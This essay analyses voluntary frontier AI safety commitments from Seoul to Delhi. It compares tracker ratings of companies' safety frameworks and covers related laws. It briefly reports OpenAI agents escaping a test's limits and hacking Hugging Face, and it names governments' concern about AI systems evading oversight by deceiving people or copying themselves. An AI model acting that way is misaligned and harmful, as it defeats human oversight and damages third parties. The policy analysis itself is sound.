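1. In Seoul each company promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if mitigations could not keep its risk below the thresholds.
2. The promise has no exception for what competitors do.
3. Companies may change how they keep the promise, but they may not withdraw it.
4. Some revised frameworks let a company go ahead with a model above its threshold because competitors are going ahead too.

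If all four are true, those frameworks contradict the Seoul commitments. The first two are clear from the text, but the other two are disputable.

The Seoul text allows "approaches (as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII)" to evolve, and the promise to halt is in paragraph IV. A company could therefore argue that it may drop the promise as long as it explains why. The wording allows this reading, but a company could then cancel a commitment meant for "the extreme" just as the extreme arrived. It makes more sense to read the passage as covering methods, such as which tests a company runs.

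The fourth premise depends on how each company defines its thresholds. The text lets companies consider "other relevant risk factors", so a company could count only the danger its model adds to what rivals have already released. Under that definition, as under Meta's "uniquely enable" test, the company would have nothing to halt as long as rivals' models were equally dangerous. But a threshold that moves whenever a competitor releases a model hardly fits undertaking IV, which refers to "pre-defined thresholds".

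Anthropic would find this defence harder to use. Version 3.0 commits the company to acknowledging when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the overall danger, but then lets it proceed. It does not name a level of risk at which Anthropic would stop whatever its competitors do. Williams and Freund find it unclear whether the company would pause even if it failed to meet the safeguards it still promises unconditionally. Under Undertaking IV, companies need a process that lets development continue only if the remaining risk stays below the threshold, and version 3.0 has no such process for a close race. The written policy is probably a breach, though Anthropic's conduct is not yet one, since the company said in February that the situation it was preparing for had not arisen.

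The best defense of these changes is that a framework has to change as knowledge does, and that a pause by one company may not reduce risk. If a careful developer stops while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace of development, and the careful one loses influence on policy and the ability to do safety research on the most capable models. Changing knowledge is a good reason to replace a poor test or redraw a threshold, but a weaker reason to remove the consequence of crossing one, since Anthropic had dealt with uncertainty before by applying ASL-3 as a precaution.

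The argument about pausing alone is stronger, but it depends on facts nobody can be sure of in advance, such as how close competitors are and how governments would react. Williams and Freund think a pause could have been a credible warning that prompted others to act. Anthropic itself accepts that delaying is worthwhile when it is far enough ahead.

If the reply is right, the Seoul promise was unwise, but a company can still break an unwise promise. The signatories knew in May 2024 that some of their competitors had not signed, and they accepted a text that made no exception for this. A company that has since changed its mind could say openly that it no longer accepts undertaking IV as written. Anthropic explained at length why it had changed its policy, but version 3.0 does not mention the Seoul commitments, which version 2.2 said the policy helped satisfy.

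## Where the assessments agree and disagree

IBM came first in a transparency ranking, but METR lists no IBM framework for severe risks. Both results can be right because the assessments measure different things. The AI Safety Index is the broadest of them. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, now publishes it twice a year.

### How the AI Safety Index works

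The Future of Life Institute's last edition before the Delhi summit came out in December 2025 and used evidence up to 8 November. It assessed eight companies on 35 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. The current harms domain includes models' results on safety benchmarks. The existential safety domain covers companies' plans and research for controlling AI that could match or exceed human abilities. Only one indicator is directly about the Seoul commitments, though the four on safety frameworks are closely related to them.

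The institute's staff collect the evidence, mostly from companies' public documents, benchmark results and investigative journalism. They also send each company a survey about things companies rarely publish, such as whistleblowing policies and internal use of new models. Five of the eight companies answered the 34 questions for the December edition: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, xAI and Z.ai.

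A panel of outside experts then assigns the grades. The December panel had eight members, mostly academics, including Stuart Russell and Yi Zeng, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing. Each reviewer graded the domains that matched their expertise, from A+ (4.3 points) to F (0), and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The Future of Life Institute averaged the grades for each domain, which needed at least three reviewers, and then averaged the six domain scores equally, so existential safety counts as much as safety frameworks.

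| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.64) | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | C (2.10) | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | C- (1.76) | C (2.08) | C (2.01) |
| Meta | D (1.06) | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai | F (0.62) | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not graded | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) |
| xAI | D (1.23) | D (1.17) | F (0.65) |
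| DeepSeek | F (0.37) | D (1.02) | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | Not graded | Not graded | F (0.33) |

Existential safety was the weakest domain in December, with no company scoring above a D. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told Fortune (2025) that reviewers found it "kind of jarring" that companies pursuing superintelligence had no plan for managing it safely.

The current edition, from July 2026, has seven reviewers, six of them from the December panel. The Future of Life Institute added two indicators, on companies' responses to serious incidents and on military use of their AI, so the grades are not strictly comparable with earlier ones.

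Small changes in the letter grades mean very little. OpenAI dropped from C+ to C by losing 0.03 points, and xAI's F is 0.05 points short of a D-. The bigger swings are harder to interpret. DeepSeek's score nearly tripled between July and December 2025 and then more than halved, although the company had no safety framework in either of the last two editions. For the December edition, the institute gave reviewers an explanation of how Chinese regulation affects companies, and two new reviewers joined the panel. These changes probably account for some of the rise.

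The index is also a poor guide to whether a company has kept its promises, because a single grade for a whole framework can go up while the framework's most important promise gets weaker. Anthropic's grade for safety frameworks rose from C+ in December to B- in July, although in between the company had given up most of its promise to pause. The same panel severely criticised that retreat, but it also thought Anthropic's framework was the most detailed of the nine companies' and gave credit for outside reviews of the company's risk reports.

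### The results side by side

The table below compares the December index with the other trackers' results. The Midas Project gave individual results for only four companies in its announcement, and "incomplete" means that a company had not publicly fulfilled every part of the Seoul promise. The transparency column gives a score out of 100, a change since 2024, or a company's place among the six that have been in every edition.

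| Company | Framework on METR's list | The Midas Project, February 2025 | Stelling and colleagues, revised version | Future of Life Institute, December 2025 | Stanford CRFM, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | B-, the highest grade | 34% | C+ (2.67) | Top two of six |
| OpenAI | Yes | – | 33% | C+ (2.31) | Bottom two of six |
| G42 | Yes | – | 24% | – | – |
| Meta | Yes | Incomplete | 21% | D (1.10) | Bottom two of six |
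| Google DeepMind | Yes | – | 20% | C (2.08) | Middle two of six |
| xAI | Yes | Incomplete | 16% | D (1.17) | 14, joint last |
| IBM | No | – | – | – | 95, first |
| Mistral | No | Incomplete | – | F in July 2026 | 37 points lower |
| Z.ai | No | – | – | D (1.12) | – |
| DeepSeek | Not a signatory | – | – | D (1.02) | 32 |
| Alibaba | Not a signatory | – | – | D- (0.98) | 26 |

Five companies appear in both the December index and the ratings by SaferAI, where Stelling and colleagues did their scoring. Both assessments ranked Anthropic first and OpenAI second of these five. SaferAI ranked Meta third, Google DeepMind fourth and xAI fifth, while the index ranked Google DeepMind third, xAI fourth and Meta fifth.

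Spearman's rank correlation measures how similar two rankings are, from 1 for identical to −1 for exactly reversed. It uses the difference between each company's two positions. Meta's positions differ by two places, Google DeepMind's and xAI's differ by one each, and the other two companies hold the same position in both rankings. The squares of these differences add up to 6, so the correlation is 1 − (6 × 6) / (5 × 24) = 0.7.

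Five companies are too few for a correlation of 0.7 to mean much. Of the 120 ways to order them, 14 would match SaferAI's order at least this closely, so chance alone would produce a correlation this high about 12% of the time. A small change in one score could also change the result considerably. If Meta had scored a tenth of a point more in the index, it would have overtaken xAI and the correlation would have been 0.9.

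### Why the same company gets different results

IBM's case is the easiest to explain, since much of what the transparency index measures is unrelated to the Seoul promise. Stanford CRFM found that the four companies selling mainly to other businesses were considerably more transparent, and that they averaged around five times as many points as the rest on the resources that go into a model. Business customers may need this information for their own legal checks, which would give IBM a commercial reason to supply it. They have less reason to ask at what point IBM would stop developing a dangerous model.

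G42's framework contains all nine of METR's elements, but SaferAI, which also scored how fully the framework dealt with them, gave it only 24%. METR's result is more useful for checking whether G42 published what it promised, and SaferAI's for judging how much the framework commits G42 to.

The assessments disagree about Meta and Google DeepMind. SaferAI scored them almost level, with Meta a point ahead, but in the December index Google DeepMind was nearly a full grade higher. Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to the narrower scope of their own assessment, since others also count things like safety research and model cards. They found that Meta's framework described possible routes to catastrophe more explicitly and made more detailed commitments to monitor models after release, while Google DeepMind's relied more on discretionary wording.

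This is only part of the explanation, because the two groups also disagreed about the frameworks themselves. The index has a separate grade for safety frameworks, and although the panel used SaferAI's own set of indicators for it, Google DeepMind still scored 2.45 to Meta's 1.62. The index's reviewers liked Google DeepMind's coverage of manipulation and misaligned models, and they criticised Meta for covering few risks and not making clear how it would halt development.

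Weighting could account for some of the disagreement. Google DeepMind beats Meta on only one of SaferAI's four dimensions, risk treatment, where it leads by 27% to 20%. SaferAI weights the dimensions equally, but if risk treatment counted double, Google DeepMind would lead overall by roughly 22% to 21%. No weighting is obviously correct, and reviewers who care most about safeguards could reasonably prefer Google DeepMind's framework.

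Scores for frameworks can also miss good practice. Z.ai told the institute that it lets outside evaluators publish their results without censorship, and the December panel singled it out as the only company to do so. SaferAI had found no such commitment in any of the twelve published frameworks, and it could not give Z.ai credit because the company had not published a framework, despite promising to.

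### How independent the trackers are

The trackers read largely the same public documents and borrow from one another, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had reached the same verdict separately.

The closest link is between SaferAI and the AI Safety Index. For the July 2026 edition, SaferAI gave the institute its indicators and its underlying evidence on the frameworks. The index's reviewers did their own grading, so their disagreement with SaferAI over Meta is real. But where both find that a framework lacks something, they may agree because they used the same evidence and indicators. The index also draws on AI Lab Watch's record of companies' safety research, and SaferAI cites AI Lab Watch for the finding that Grok 4 exceeded the limits in xAI's draft framework.

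Some of the benchmarks in the December index came from the Center for AI Safety, whose public dashboard lists Dan Hendrycks, xAI's safety adviser, as a co-author. This is a potential conflict of interest, but there is no sign that it helped xAI, which received an F for current harms.

More seriously, the institute grades companies partly on how they respond to it. One of the ten indicators for information sharing is whether a company answered the index's survey. Another is whether it endorsed the October 2025 statement on superintelligence, which the institute issued. Each reviewer decides how to weight the indicators, so outsiders can't tell how many points a company loses for ignoring the survey or disagreeing with the statement.

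Meta did not answer the survey for the December edition but did for the next one, while xAI did the opposite. Meta's grade for information sharing then rose from D- to D+, and xAI's fell from C to D. The survey is unlikely to be the only reason, since Meta's grades also rose and xAI's also fell in other domains. But answering it can help in those domains too, because the answers give reviewers evidence they would not otherwise have.

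The same domain also covers lobbying. The December panel marked Meta down for fighting AI safety laws and for its leaders' dismissive comments about existential risk. Both are worth knowing about a company, but they have little to do with how openly it shares information. Without this domain, Meta would have come fourth in December instead of sixth.

The transparency index is the most independent of the four scored assessments. It comes from university researchers, most of its indicators have nothing to do with catastrophic risk, and its advisory board includes the economist Daron Acemoglu and Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who co-wrote a book on AI "snake oil". The index also puts xAI at the bottom, which is stronger evidence that xAI's disclosure is poor than another low ranking from a group focused on catastrophic risk would be.

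### What the critics say

The most obvious objection to the AI Safety Index is that the institute and its reviewers may be biased, as Axios pointed out. One reviewer, Sneha Revanur, runs Encode, which advocates AI regulation. Another, David Krueger, called the companies' lack of progress on credible safety plans "scandalous" in a statement published with the July 2026 grades.

Someone who thinks existential risk is exaggerated could leave the existential safety domain out of the December scores and average the other five. Anthropic would then get a B- and xAI a D+, but the order of all eight companies would stay the same. The reviewers' concern about existential risk therefore lowered the grades through that domain without changing the ranking. It may also have affected their grading in the other domains, but this calculation can't detect that.

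In its defence, the institute says that it chose reviewers for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest, and that it publishes the evidence they used, which sceptical readers can examine for themselves. But it keeps individual grades confidential, so if one reviewer gave a company a B and another an F, readers would see only an average. SaferAI is more open on this point and publishes an explanation for each of its 780 scores.

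Reviewers interpreted the same evidence differently. On governance in July, some found little to evaluate at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers there. The lack of reports could mean that a company treats its staff well, or that nobody dared to complain. There is no fixed rule for such cases, so grades at the bottom of the table depend heavily on what each reviewer assumes.

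Mistral objected on different grounds, telling Axios that the index penalises companies that release their model weights, because their customers can add whatever safety controls they need. It also argued that open models, which anyone can examine, are a check on a few companies deciding in private what is safe.

The assessments differ in how they treat open weights. In December the panel advised Meta to be more cautious about releasing weights, and two reviewers doubted that releasing the weights of the most advanced systems did more good than harm. But the index also counted open weights in companies' favour, as support for outside safety research. In the transparency index, open developers did better than closed ones in every domain, although Mistral's own score fell sharply. Openness does not explain why Mistral has no safety framework, since Meta has released open models and published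 one.

A third objection is that every tracker judges companies mainly by what the companies choose to publish. The institute concedes that it often can't tell poor safety practice from poor disclosure, and that it has to assume companies' official reports are true. This is a strong objection to using the grades to measure how safe a company is, but a weaker one to using them to judge whether it kept a promise to publish something.

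Tegmark also argues that the grading changes companies' behaviour. He told Axios that the survey was already affecting discussions inside companies, and that more than half of them now answer it, after showing almost no interest at first. The rise in participation is easy to check, but the only evidence for the effect on internal discussions is his own account. The July panel's finding that leading companies had retreated from their commitments suggests that this effect is limited.

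### Which findings depend on the method

The most secure findings are those that readers can check for themselves. METR, SaferAI and the institute all list Mistral and Z.ai as having no published framework. They share sources, but that matters little here because a single published document would prove them wrong. The Midas Project, SaferAI and the institute's reviewers all criticised vague thresholds, which readers can also check by opening the frameworks and seeing how few contain a number.

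Anthropic's lead is the most consistent result in the rankings. It came first with The Midas Project, SaferAI and the AI Safety Index, and second in the transparency index among the six companies that have been in every edition. But none of the three that grade safety gave it more than a B-. Each also chose its own standards, so SaferAI's 34% and the AI Safety Index's C+ don't measure the same thing, and a more lenient grader could have given Anthropic an A based on the same documents.

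OpenAI's rank is less consistent. It is a close second in SaferAI's ranking and second in the AI Safety Index, but in the bottom two of the six regular entrants on transparency. The order of Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI depends on whether an assessment covers only frameworks, how it weights them, and, in Meta's case, whether it counts lobbying and a survey reply. G42 ranks third only in the assessment by SaferAI, which helped write G42's framework, and IBM ranks first only in the transparency index.

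The findings on outside oversight partly overlap. SaferAI found few firm commitments to independent checks in the frameworks, and the institute's panel found almost no truly independent reviews of companies' safety tests. The panel's finding adds to SaferAI's because the panel examined what companies had done as well as what they had written. Neither could rule out reviews that companies had commissioned and kept private.

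## How the Paris and Delhi summits treated the earlier promises

All of these assessments came from outside government. Governments did not review the Seoul commitments at the Paris summit in February 2025 or at the Delhi summit a year later, though both were obvious occasions to do so. The Paris statement has half a sentence about them, and the Delhi declaration does not mention them.

### The Paris statement

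In the closing statement of the AI Action Summit (2025), governments commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits for advancing cooperation on AI safety and added that "we note the voluntary commitments launched there". Diplomats often "note" something to acknowledge it without endorsing it. The statement does not mention frontier models, severe risks or the deadline that fell on the summit's opening day, and it includes no request to check whether companies had met that deadline. Most of the text is about wider access to AI, open models, energy use and jobs.

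The timing partly excuses the lack of a verdict. Some companies had released their frameworks only that week, so nobody could have expected a considered verdict on each one. But governments could have asked for one to be given later. They listed four future events at which they would follow up on "our commitments", and nothing they listed concerned the companies' frameworks.

Fifty-eight countries signed the statement, along with the EU and the African Union Commission. The United States and the United Kingdom did not, although eleven of the twenty companies that made the Seoul promise are American and the UK had announced the commitments together with South Korea. *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj et al., 2026), an essay collection from the think tank Carnegie India, describes their reasons. The British government thought the statement lacked clarity on global governance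 and did not go far enough on national security. Vice President JD Vance gave the American position in a speech, in which he wanted the discussion to move on to AI's opportunities and warned that excessive European regulation could hold back innovation. Apparently the UK wanted the statement to say more about risk and the US wanted it to say less, but neither complained that it failed to check on the companies.

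### No official list of who complied

Neither summit text contains an account of which companies met the deadline. The UK government's page for the commitments doesn't have one either.

In July 2025 a member of the UK Parliament asked what the government was doing to make sure that companies honoured the promises. Feryal Clark, then a junior technology minister, replied that the government expected all signatories "to stand by their agreements" and that the AI Security Institute was discussing the frameworks with all major developers, as Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) records.

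Another question was about the government's assessment of Google's compliance, given that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card. Clark gave almost the same answer and welcomed Google's new framework and its plans to publish safety cases, according to Parallel Parliament's *Google* (2025). Clark did not assess whether Google had complied. The institute's private discussions may well have improved some frameworks, but the public could not tell from them which companies had kept their promises.

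The subject came up again after several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test in July 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to the AI minister on 4 September. In the letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked whether the government still thinks companies' voluntary commitments are sufficient or is considering new legal requirements.

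### The thresholds that governments promised

Governments had also set themselves a task for Paris. In the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), ministers from 27 countries and an EU representative planned to work with companies, researchers and civil society to identify the thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without mitigations. They hoped to have proposals ready before the summit.

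They had already agreed on two kinds of dangerous capability. One was meaningful help for non-state groups trying to make or use chemical or biological weapons. The other was an AI system's ability to evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They still had the harder task of deciding how much of either capability was too much and how to measure it.

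Neither the Paris statement nor the Delhi declaration contains such a threshold or refers to the work. Yet 21 of the 27 countries signed the Paris statement, and 25 endorsed the Delhi declaration. Officials may have exchanged proposals in private, but neither summit's main document includes any results.

This is hard to call a broken promise in the strict sense. The UK government announced at the time that countries had agreed to develop "shared risk thresholds", but in the statement itself ministers described only a plan and an "ambition", which gave them at least as much leeway as the companies had given themselves.

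The omission still made it harder to judge the companies. A shared threshold for biological risk, for instance, would have let outsiders check whether each framework was at least that strict. The trackers had to invent their own standards instead.

Governments did more about another part of the ministerial statement, in which they recognised their role in promoting credible outside evaluations. The British and American AI safety institutes went on to test models before and after release. The British one became the AI Security Institute days after the Paris summit, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025.

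### The Delhi declaration

The official text of the 2026 AI Impact Summit declaration lists 89 endorsers: 87 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development. Other published totals range from 88 to 92. This time the United States and the United Kingdom endorsed it, as did China and Russia.

The declaration has seven themes, including skills, science, energy efficiency and access to computing resources. The section closest to the subject of the Seoul commitments is a short one called "Secure and Trusted AI", in which governments recognise the importance of security and of "industry-led voluntary measures". That phrase could cover the Seoul commitments, but also almost anything else a company does without being legally required to. The section also introduces a Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of tools, benchmarks and good practices that countries and companies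 can choose to use.

Bharadwaj points out that the word "safety" does not appear in the declaration, although one of the working groups behind the summit was called "Safe and Trusted AI". Avoiding the word may have helped the declaration attract so many signatures. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser who spoke for the United States in Delhi, said that his government "totally" rejected global governance of AI. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) suggests that Washington could still endorse the declaration because its contents were voluntary and non-binding. But the Seoul commitments were also voluntary, so this does not fully explain why governments left them out.

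Yoshua Bengio presented the new *International AI Safety Report* at the summit, so delegates had access to a recent account of companies' safety frameworks, but governments did not use it in the declaration.

### What companies promised in Delhi

India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced a separate set of company promises, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, on 19 February. Thirteen companies signed, according to Singh's essay in the Carnegie India collection. *The Big Picture* (2026), a summary by the consultancy The Asia Group, lists eleven: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and the Indian developers BharatGen, Gnani AI, Sarvam AI and Soket.

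The first seven had all signed the Seoul commitments, and all have a framework on METR's list. None of the eight Seoul signatories without a framework is among the eleven. The new promises, like the old ones, seem to have attracted mainly companies that were already taking part in such efforts.

The companies promised to publish anonymised, aggregated statistics on how people use their AI, to help governments understand its effects on jobs, skills and productivity. They can share the data directly or through international collaborations, as Kumar (2026) explains in *What is the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments Framework?* They also promised to work on better tests of how well AI performs in different languages and cultures, especially in the Global South.

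| | Seoul commitments | Delhi commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Severe risks from frontier models | Economic use of AI; performance across languages and cultures |
| Main thing to publish | A safety framework with thresholds | Statistics on how people use AI |
| Deadline | Paris summit, February 2025 | Next summit, for the usage statistics |
| Reporting | Public transparency, but no named channel | Expected through existing schemes, such as the Hiroshima AI Process |
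| Duty to halt a dangerous model | Yes, if mitigations cannot keep risk below the threshold | No |

The most important difference is in the last row. A company might have to delay or abandon a valuable product to keep its Seoul promise. The two Delhi undertakings are much easier to keep because neither could require that.

Anyone will be able to see whether a company has published the promised usage statistics by the next summit. Judging whether it has published enough will be harder, because there is no agreed minimum and a company could release just a single chart of its most popular uses.

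The language promise is vaguer. Companies promised to "strengthen" testing, but not to cover a given number of languages or reach a given level of performance, and Construction World's *India Unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments* reports that they keep flexibility in choosing tools and methods. The Seoul text at least called for thresholds that somebody could check.

Delhi improved on reporting, at least in principle. The Asia Group expects companies to report progress through established channels such as the Hiroshima AI Process, a G7-backed scheme in which companies voluntarily disclose how they manage the risks of advanced AI. But Munkhbayar, Nadgir and colleagues (2026), who studied its first round of reports, found that the scheme's flexibility made companies hard to compare and left it unclear what the reports were for and who was meant to read them. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process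 Reporting Framework* (2026), updated in March, promised a streamlined second version.

Vaishnaw did not refer to any of this at the announcement. The transcript in Digital Watch's *Announcement of New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments* (2026) does not mention a deadline, anyone to check the results, or what seven of the companies had promised in Seoul.

### An abandoned agenda or a neglected one

Mark Brakel, policy director at the Future of Life Institute, thought the official outcome in Delhi left out the most serious problems, including child safety, national security and loss of control, even though people in the corridors discussed them "with greater urgency than ever" (Nolan, 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). Some policymakers told Nolan that the shift from governance to commerce had begun in Paris, and that Delhi often felt like a trade fair.

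Stuart Russell, one of the index's reviewers, was more positive. He told Nolan it was a good sign that companies had made any commitments at all, and he hoped these would lead to binding international agreements. In Free Malaysia Today's *Global summit calls for secure, trustworthy, robust AI* (2026), he called the commitments announced at the end of the summit "not completely inconsequential". He was welcoming a possible first step, but the Seoul commitments had been one too, and governments had not yet followed them up.

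Nidhi Singh of Carnegie India defends the new agenda. Singh argues that the earlier summits concentrated on how to develop frontier models safely and paid too little attention to who controls the resources behind AI, or whether it works for people whom technology has served badly. Singh adds that rules written mainly around the leading developers could entrench their advantage. Singh therefore values Delhi for treating development as a legitimate aim of international cooperation in its own right, without waiting for the safety questions to be answered. ISAS, a research institute in Singapore, similarly credits India with widening a debate that had focused heavily on frontier risks (ISAS 2026).

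The language promise is good evidence for Singh's view. Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026), in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, call it "a massive step forward" after years of work by researchers and campaigners. They point out that many languages with millions of speakers appear in only one set of tests. Translating an English test is often not enough. A health test written for Western users may have little about tuberculosis, which is far more common in India, and so miss questions Indian patients would ask. A wrong answer to those patients is also a safety problem, though a different kind from those the Seoul commitments address.

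The two views conflict less than they seem to. Singh gives good reasons for adding new subjects, but they don't justify leaving the old ones unfinished. Sixty-three of the 89 endorsers had not signed the Seoul ministerial statement, and many of them may have cared little about thresholds for frontier models. The other 26, including India, had signed it and could have asked for a single sentence about the earlier promises without taking anything away from skills, languages or access. Delhi also did not fully meet the needs Singh describes. Nolan notes that the declaration calls for equitable AI but does not address the fact that a handful of countries and companies hold most of the computing power, data and expertise.

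### Plans for a review in Geneva

The usage statistics are due by the next summit, which Switzerland will host in Geneva in 2027, so it is too early to say that any company has missed the deadline. Bhatia and colleagues discuss how companies should carry out the language promise but do not grade anyone's progress. They want companies to publish detailed results periodically and let independent researchers run their own tests, neither of which the announcement required.

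The Delhi declaration does not provide for a review of the Seoul or Delhi commitments in Geneva. DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what’s next for AI governance?* (2026) looked instead to the UN's Global Dialogue, planned for July 2026, to determine whether the Delhi principles would become enforceable standards. Singh expects the emphasis on development to be hard to reverse by the time the Swiss summit opens, which would leave less room for the Seoul promises unless the hosts put them back on the agenda. Switzerland signed the 2024 ministerial statement, so it has a reason to ask what happened to the thresholds.

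The nonprofit Partnership on AI has the most direct plan for checking whether the promises were kept. In *Building Momentum*, published the week after the Delhi summit, it promised to track the commitments from all four summits and to state "exactly where we stand on implementation". It also planned regular calls from spring 2026 to prepare recommendations for the Swiss hosts. Partnership on AI works closely with the industry, and speakers from Microsoft and Google DeepMind took part in its Delhi event. Those ties could get it information that other trackers lack, but could also make it more reluctant to name a company that has broken a commitment.

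## What the record shows about voluntary commitments

Companies made new promises at the Delhi summit, but governments did not use it to check whether the old ones had been kept. Whether that matters depends on what voluntary promises can achieve. Some supporters expect them to make companies compete on safety, and others see them as preparation for legislation. Critics think they mainly improve companies' reputations. These views can be tested against the Seoul record and against an older set of promises, which researchers have checked almost clause by clause.

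### The 2023 promises to the White House

In July 2023, seven companies made eight AI safety promises to the Biden administration. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. Ten of the sixteen also signed the Seoul commitments, including NVIDIA, which signed late.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned these promises into 30 yes-or-no questions to find out whether the companies had kept them. The promise to protect model weights, for example, became three: whether a company keeps the weights in a secure environment, whether it limits access to staff who need it, and whether it has a programme for detecting insider threats. A company got a point only if its own public documents, up to 31 December 2024, contained enough evidence. Two researchers separately answered all 480 questions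 (30 for each company). They agreed on 76% and settled the rest with their co-authors. Vague wording in the promises caused much of the disagreement.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, or 25 points out of 30, and Apple came last with four points.

| Promise | Average score | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Mark AI-generated audio and images | 92% | Eight companies got full marks without making such models |
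| Report publicly on models | 64% | All sixteen described capabilities; five published safety evaluations |
| Study risks to society | 55% | Only Google and Inflection AI got credit for empowering their trust and safety teams |
| Share information about risks | 53% | All sixteen had joined a forum; only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing with the US government |
| Red-team models | 35% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic covered every listed risk |
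| Help with society's greatest challenges | 35% | No company got credit for helping citizens understand AI |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored 0% |
| Protect model weights | 17% | Eleven companies scored 0% |

The paper gives the last figure as 17% in its abstract but 23% in its results. The difference comes entirely from Palantir's score, which is 0% in one place and 100% in the other. The lower figure fits better with the statement that no company earned full marks for this promise. The overall average rounds to 53% either way.

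Companies did best on commitments that required little of them or helped them sell their products. All sixteen described what their models can do, which is also advertising. Joining a forum is easier than giving a government institute access to a model. The Seoul frameworks look similar. All twelve on METR's list have a process for updating the policy, but only eight have conditions for halting development.

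The scores measure what the companies disclosed publicly, not how many promises they kept. Only the promise on public reporting required them to publish anything, so a company with excellent security could still score 0% if it published nothing about it. That may have been the right choice, since a full description of its defences would help a thief. Some companies may also have given governments confidential information, and the researchers may have missed documents that were hard to find on company websites.

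The scores could also be too high, because Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step, even when a company's other conduct worked against the same goal. Meta, for example, got its point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms makes abuse harder to detect.

A missing document is weaker evidence of inaction if the company had a reason to withhold it. Secrecy may well explain the low scores for security. But a reward for reporting flaws works only if outsiders know about it, so the eight zeros for rewards are fairly good evidence that those companies offered none for their AI systems. Seoul signatories that published no framework can't cite secrecy as a reason, because they had promised to publish one.

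### The race to the top

For public promises to set off a race to the top, four things have to be true:

1. Companies publish promises that outsiders can compare.
2. Customers, staff, investors or governments reward the companies with the better ones.
3. Competitors respond by matching or beating them.
4. The improvements last when safety becomes expensive.

Outsiders can compare the frameworks, at least roughly, as SaferAI did with its scores.

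There is much less evidence of rewards. An insurer has donated to an auditing nonprofit, and more companies now answer the Future of Life Institute's survey, but neither is an example of a company winning business because its framework is better. Governments have not been selective either. xAI received an F from the institute in July 2026 and was one of six companies that signed a safety accord at the White House that September.

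A shared deadline explains the burst of new frameworks before the Paris summit better than rivalry between companies does, since the growth stopped once the date had passed. Companies in a race would also copy their competitors' best ideas, yet even the top framework in SaferAI's study scored 20 points below what it could have reached by doing so. Some gap was to be expected because copying takes time, but the fuller frameworks that followed came as legal deadlines approached, which makes the law a more likely cause than rivalry.

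More hopefully, the White House study found that members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, against 41% for the other ten companies. The Forum publishes technical guidance on frameworks, so its members may have learned from one another, or the companies already doing the most may have been the ones that joined. Similarly, the first seven companies to sign the commitments averaged 69%, while the eight that signed in September 2023 averaged 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence, and Wang and colleagues think the first group's business practices probably fitted the promises better from the start. Without scores from before July 2023, nobody can tell how much the promises changed what companies did.

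The argument for voluntary commitments is weakest on whether improvements last. Several frameworks now let a company weaken its safeguards if a competitor's are weaker, so competition can lower standards as well as raise them. Launches also create pressure to lower standards, though on a smaller scale. Google and xAI each released a major model weeks before publishing its safety report.

Companies sometimes improved after outsiders criticised them by name. Google identified its outside testers after parliamentarians complained, and xAI published a model card for Grok 4 after a researcher at a rival company called its absence reckless. The pressure came from critics rather than the market, and these disclosures cost the companies little. Shaming a company into delaying a valuable model would be much harder.

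### A rehearsal for law

The second argument is that lawmakers can watch companies try different practices and then write the ones that work into law, which also binds companies that never volunteered.

Frameworks have entered the law. The EU gave its AI Act final approval on 21 May 2024, the day the Seoul commitments became public. The Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. Providers of the riskiest models must assess and reduce severe risks, and the EU's Code of Practice sets out one way to show they are doing so.

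The Code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign it must still obey the Act. Meta refused to sign, so it has to show compliance by other means. A company that signs must write a framework and go ahead with a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. This is close to the Seoul promise to halt and has the same weakness, since the company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. Unlike under the Seoul text, the European Commission can question the company's judgement. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission's power to fine these providers began on 2 August 2026, with a maximum of 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

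California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its strictest duties on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework, follow it, explain any material change within 30 days, and publish a report on a new frontier model no later than its release. If that rule had existed in 2025, releasing Grok 4 six weeks before its model card would probably have been a violation. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is small compared with the cost of delaying a frontier model. SB 53 has no equivalent of the Seoul promise to halt.

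*Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment (Ziosi et al., 2026), says SB 53 has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. It describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management while giving government bodies the power to verify their claims. After finishing their work on the report, one of its writers joined Anthropic and one of its advisers joined OpenAI.

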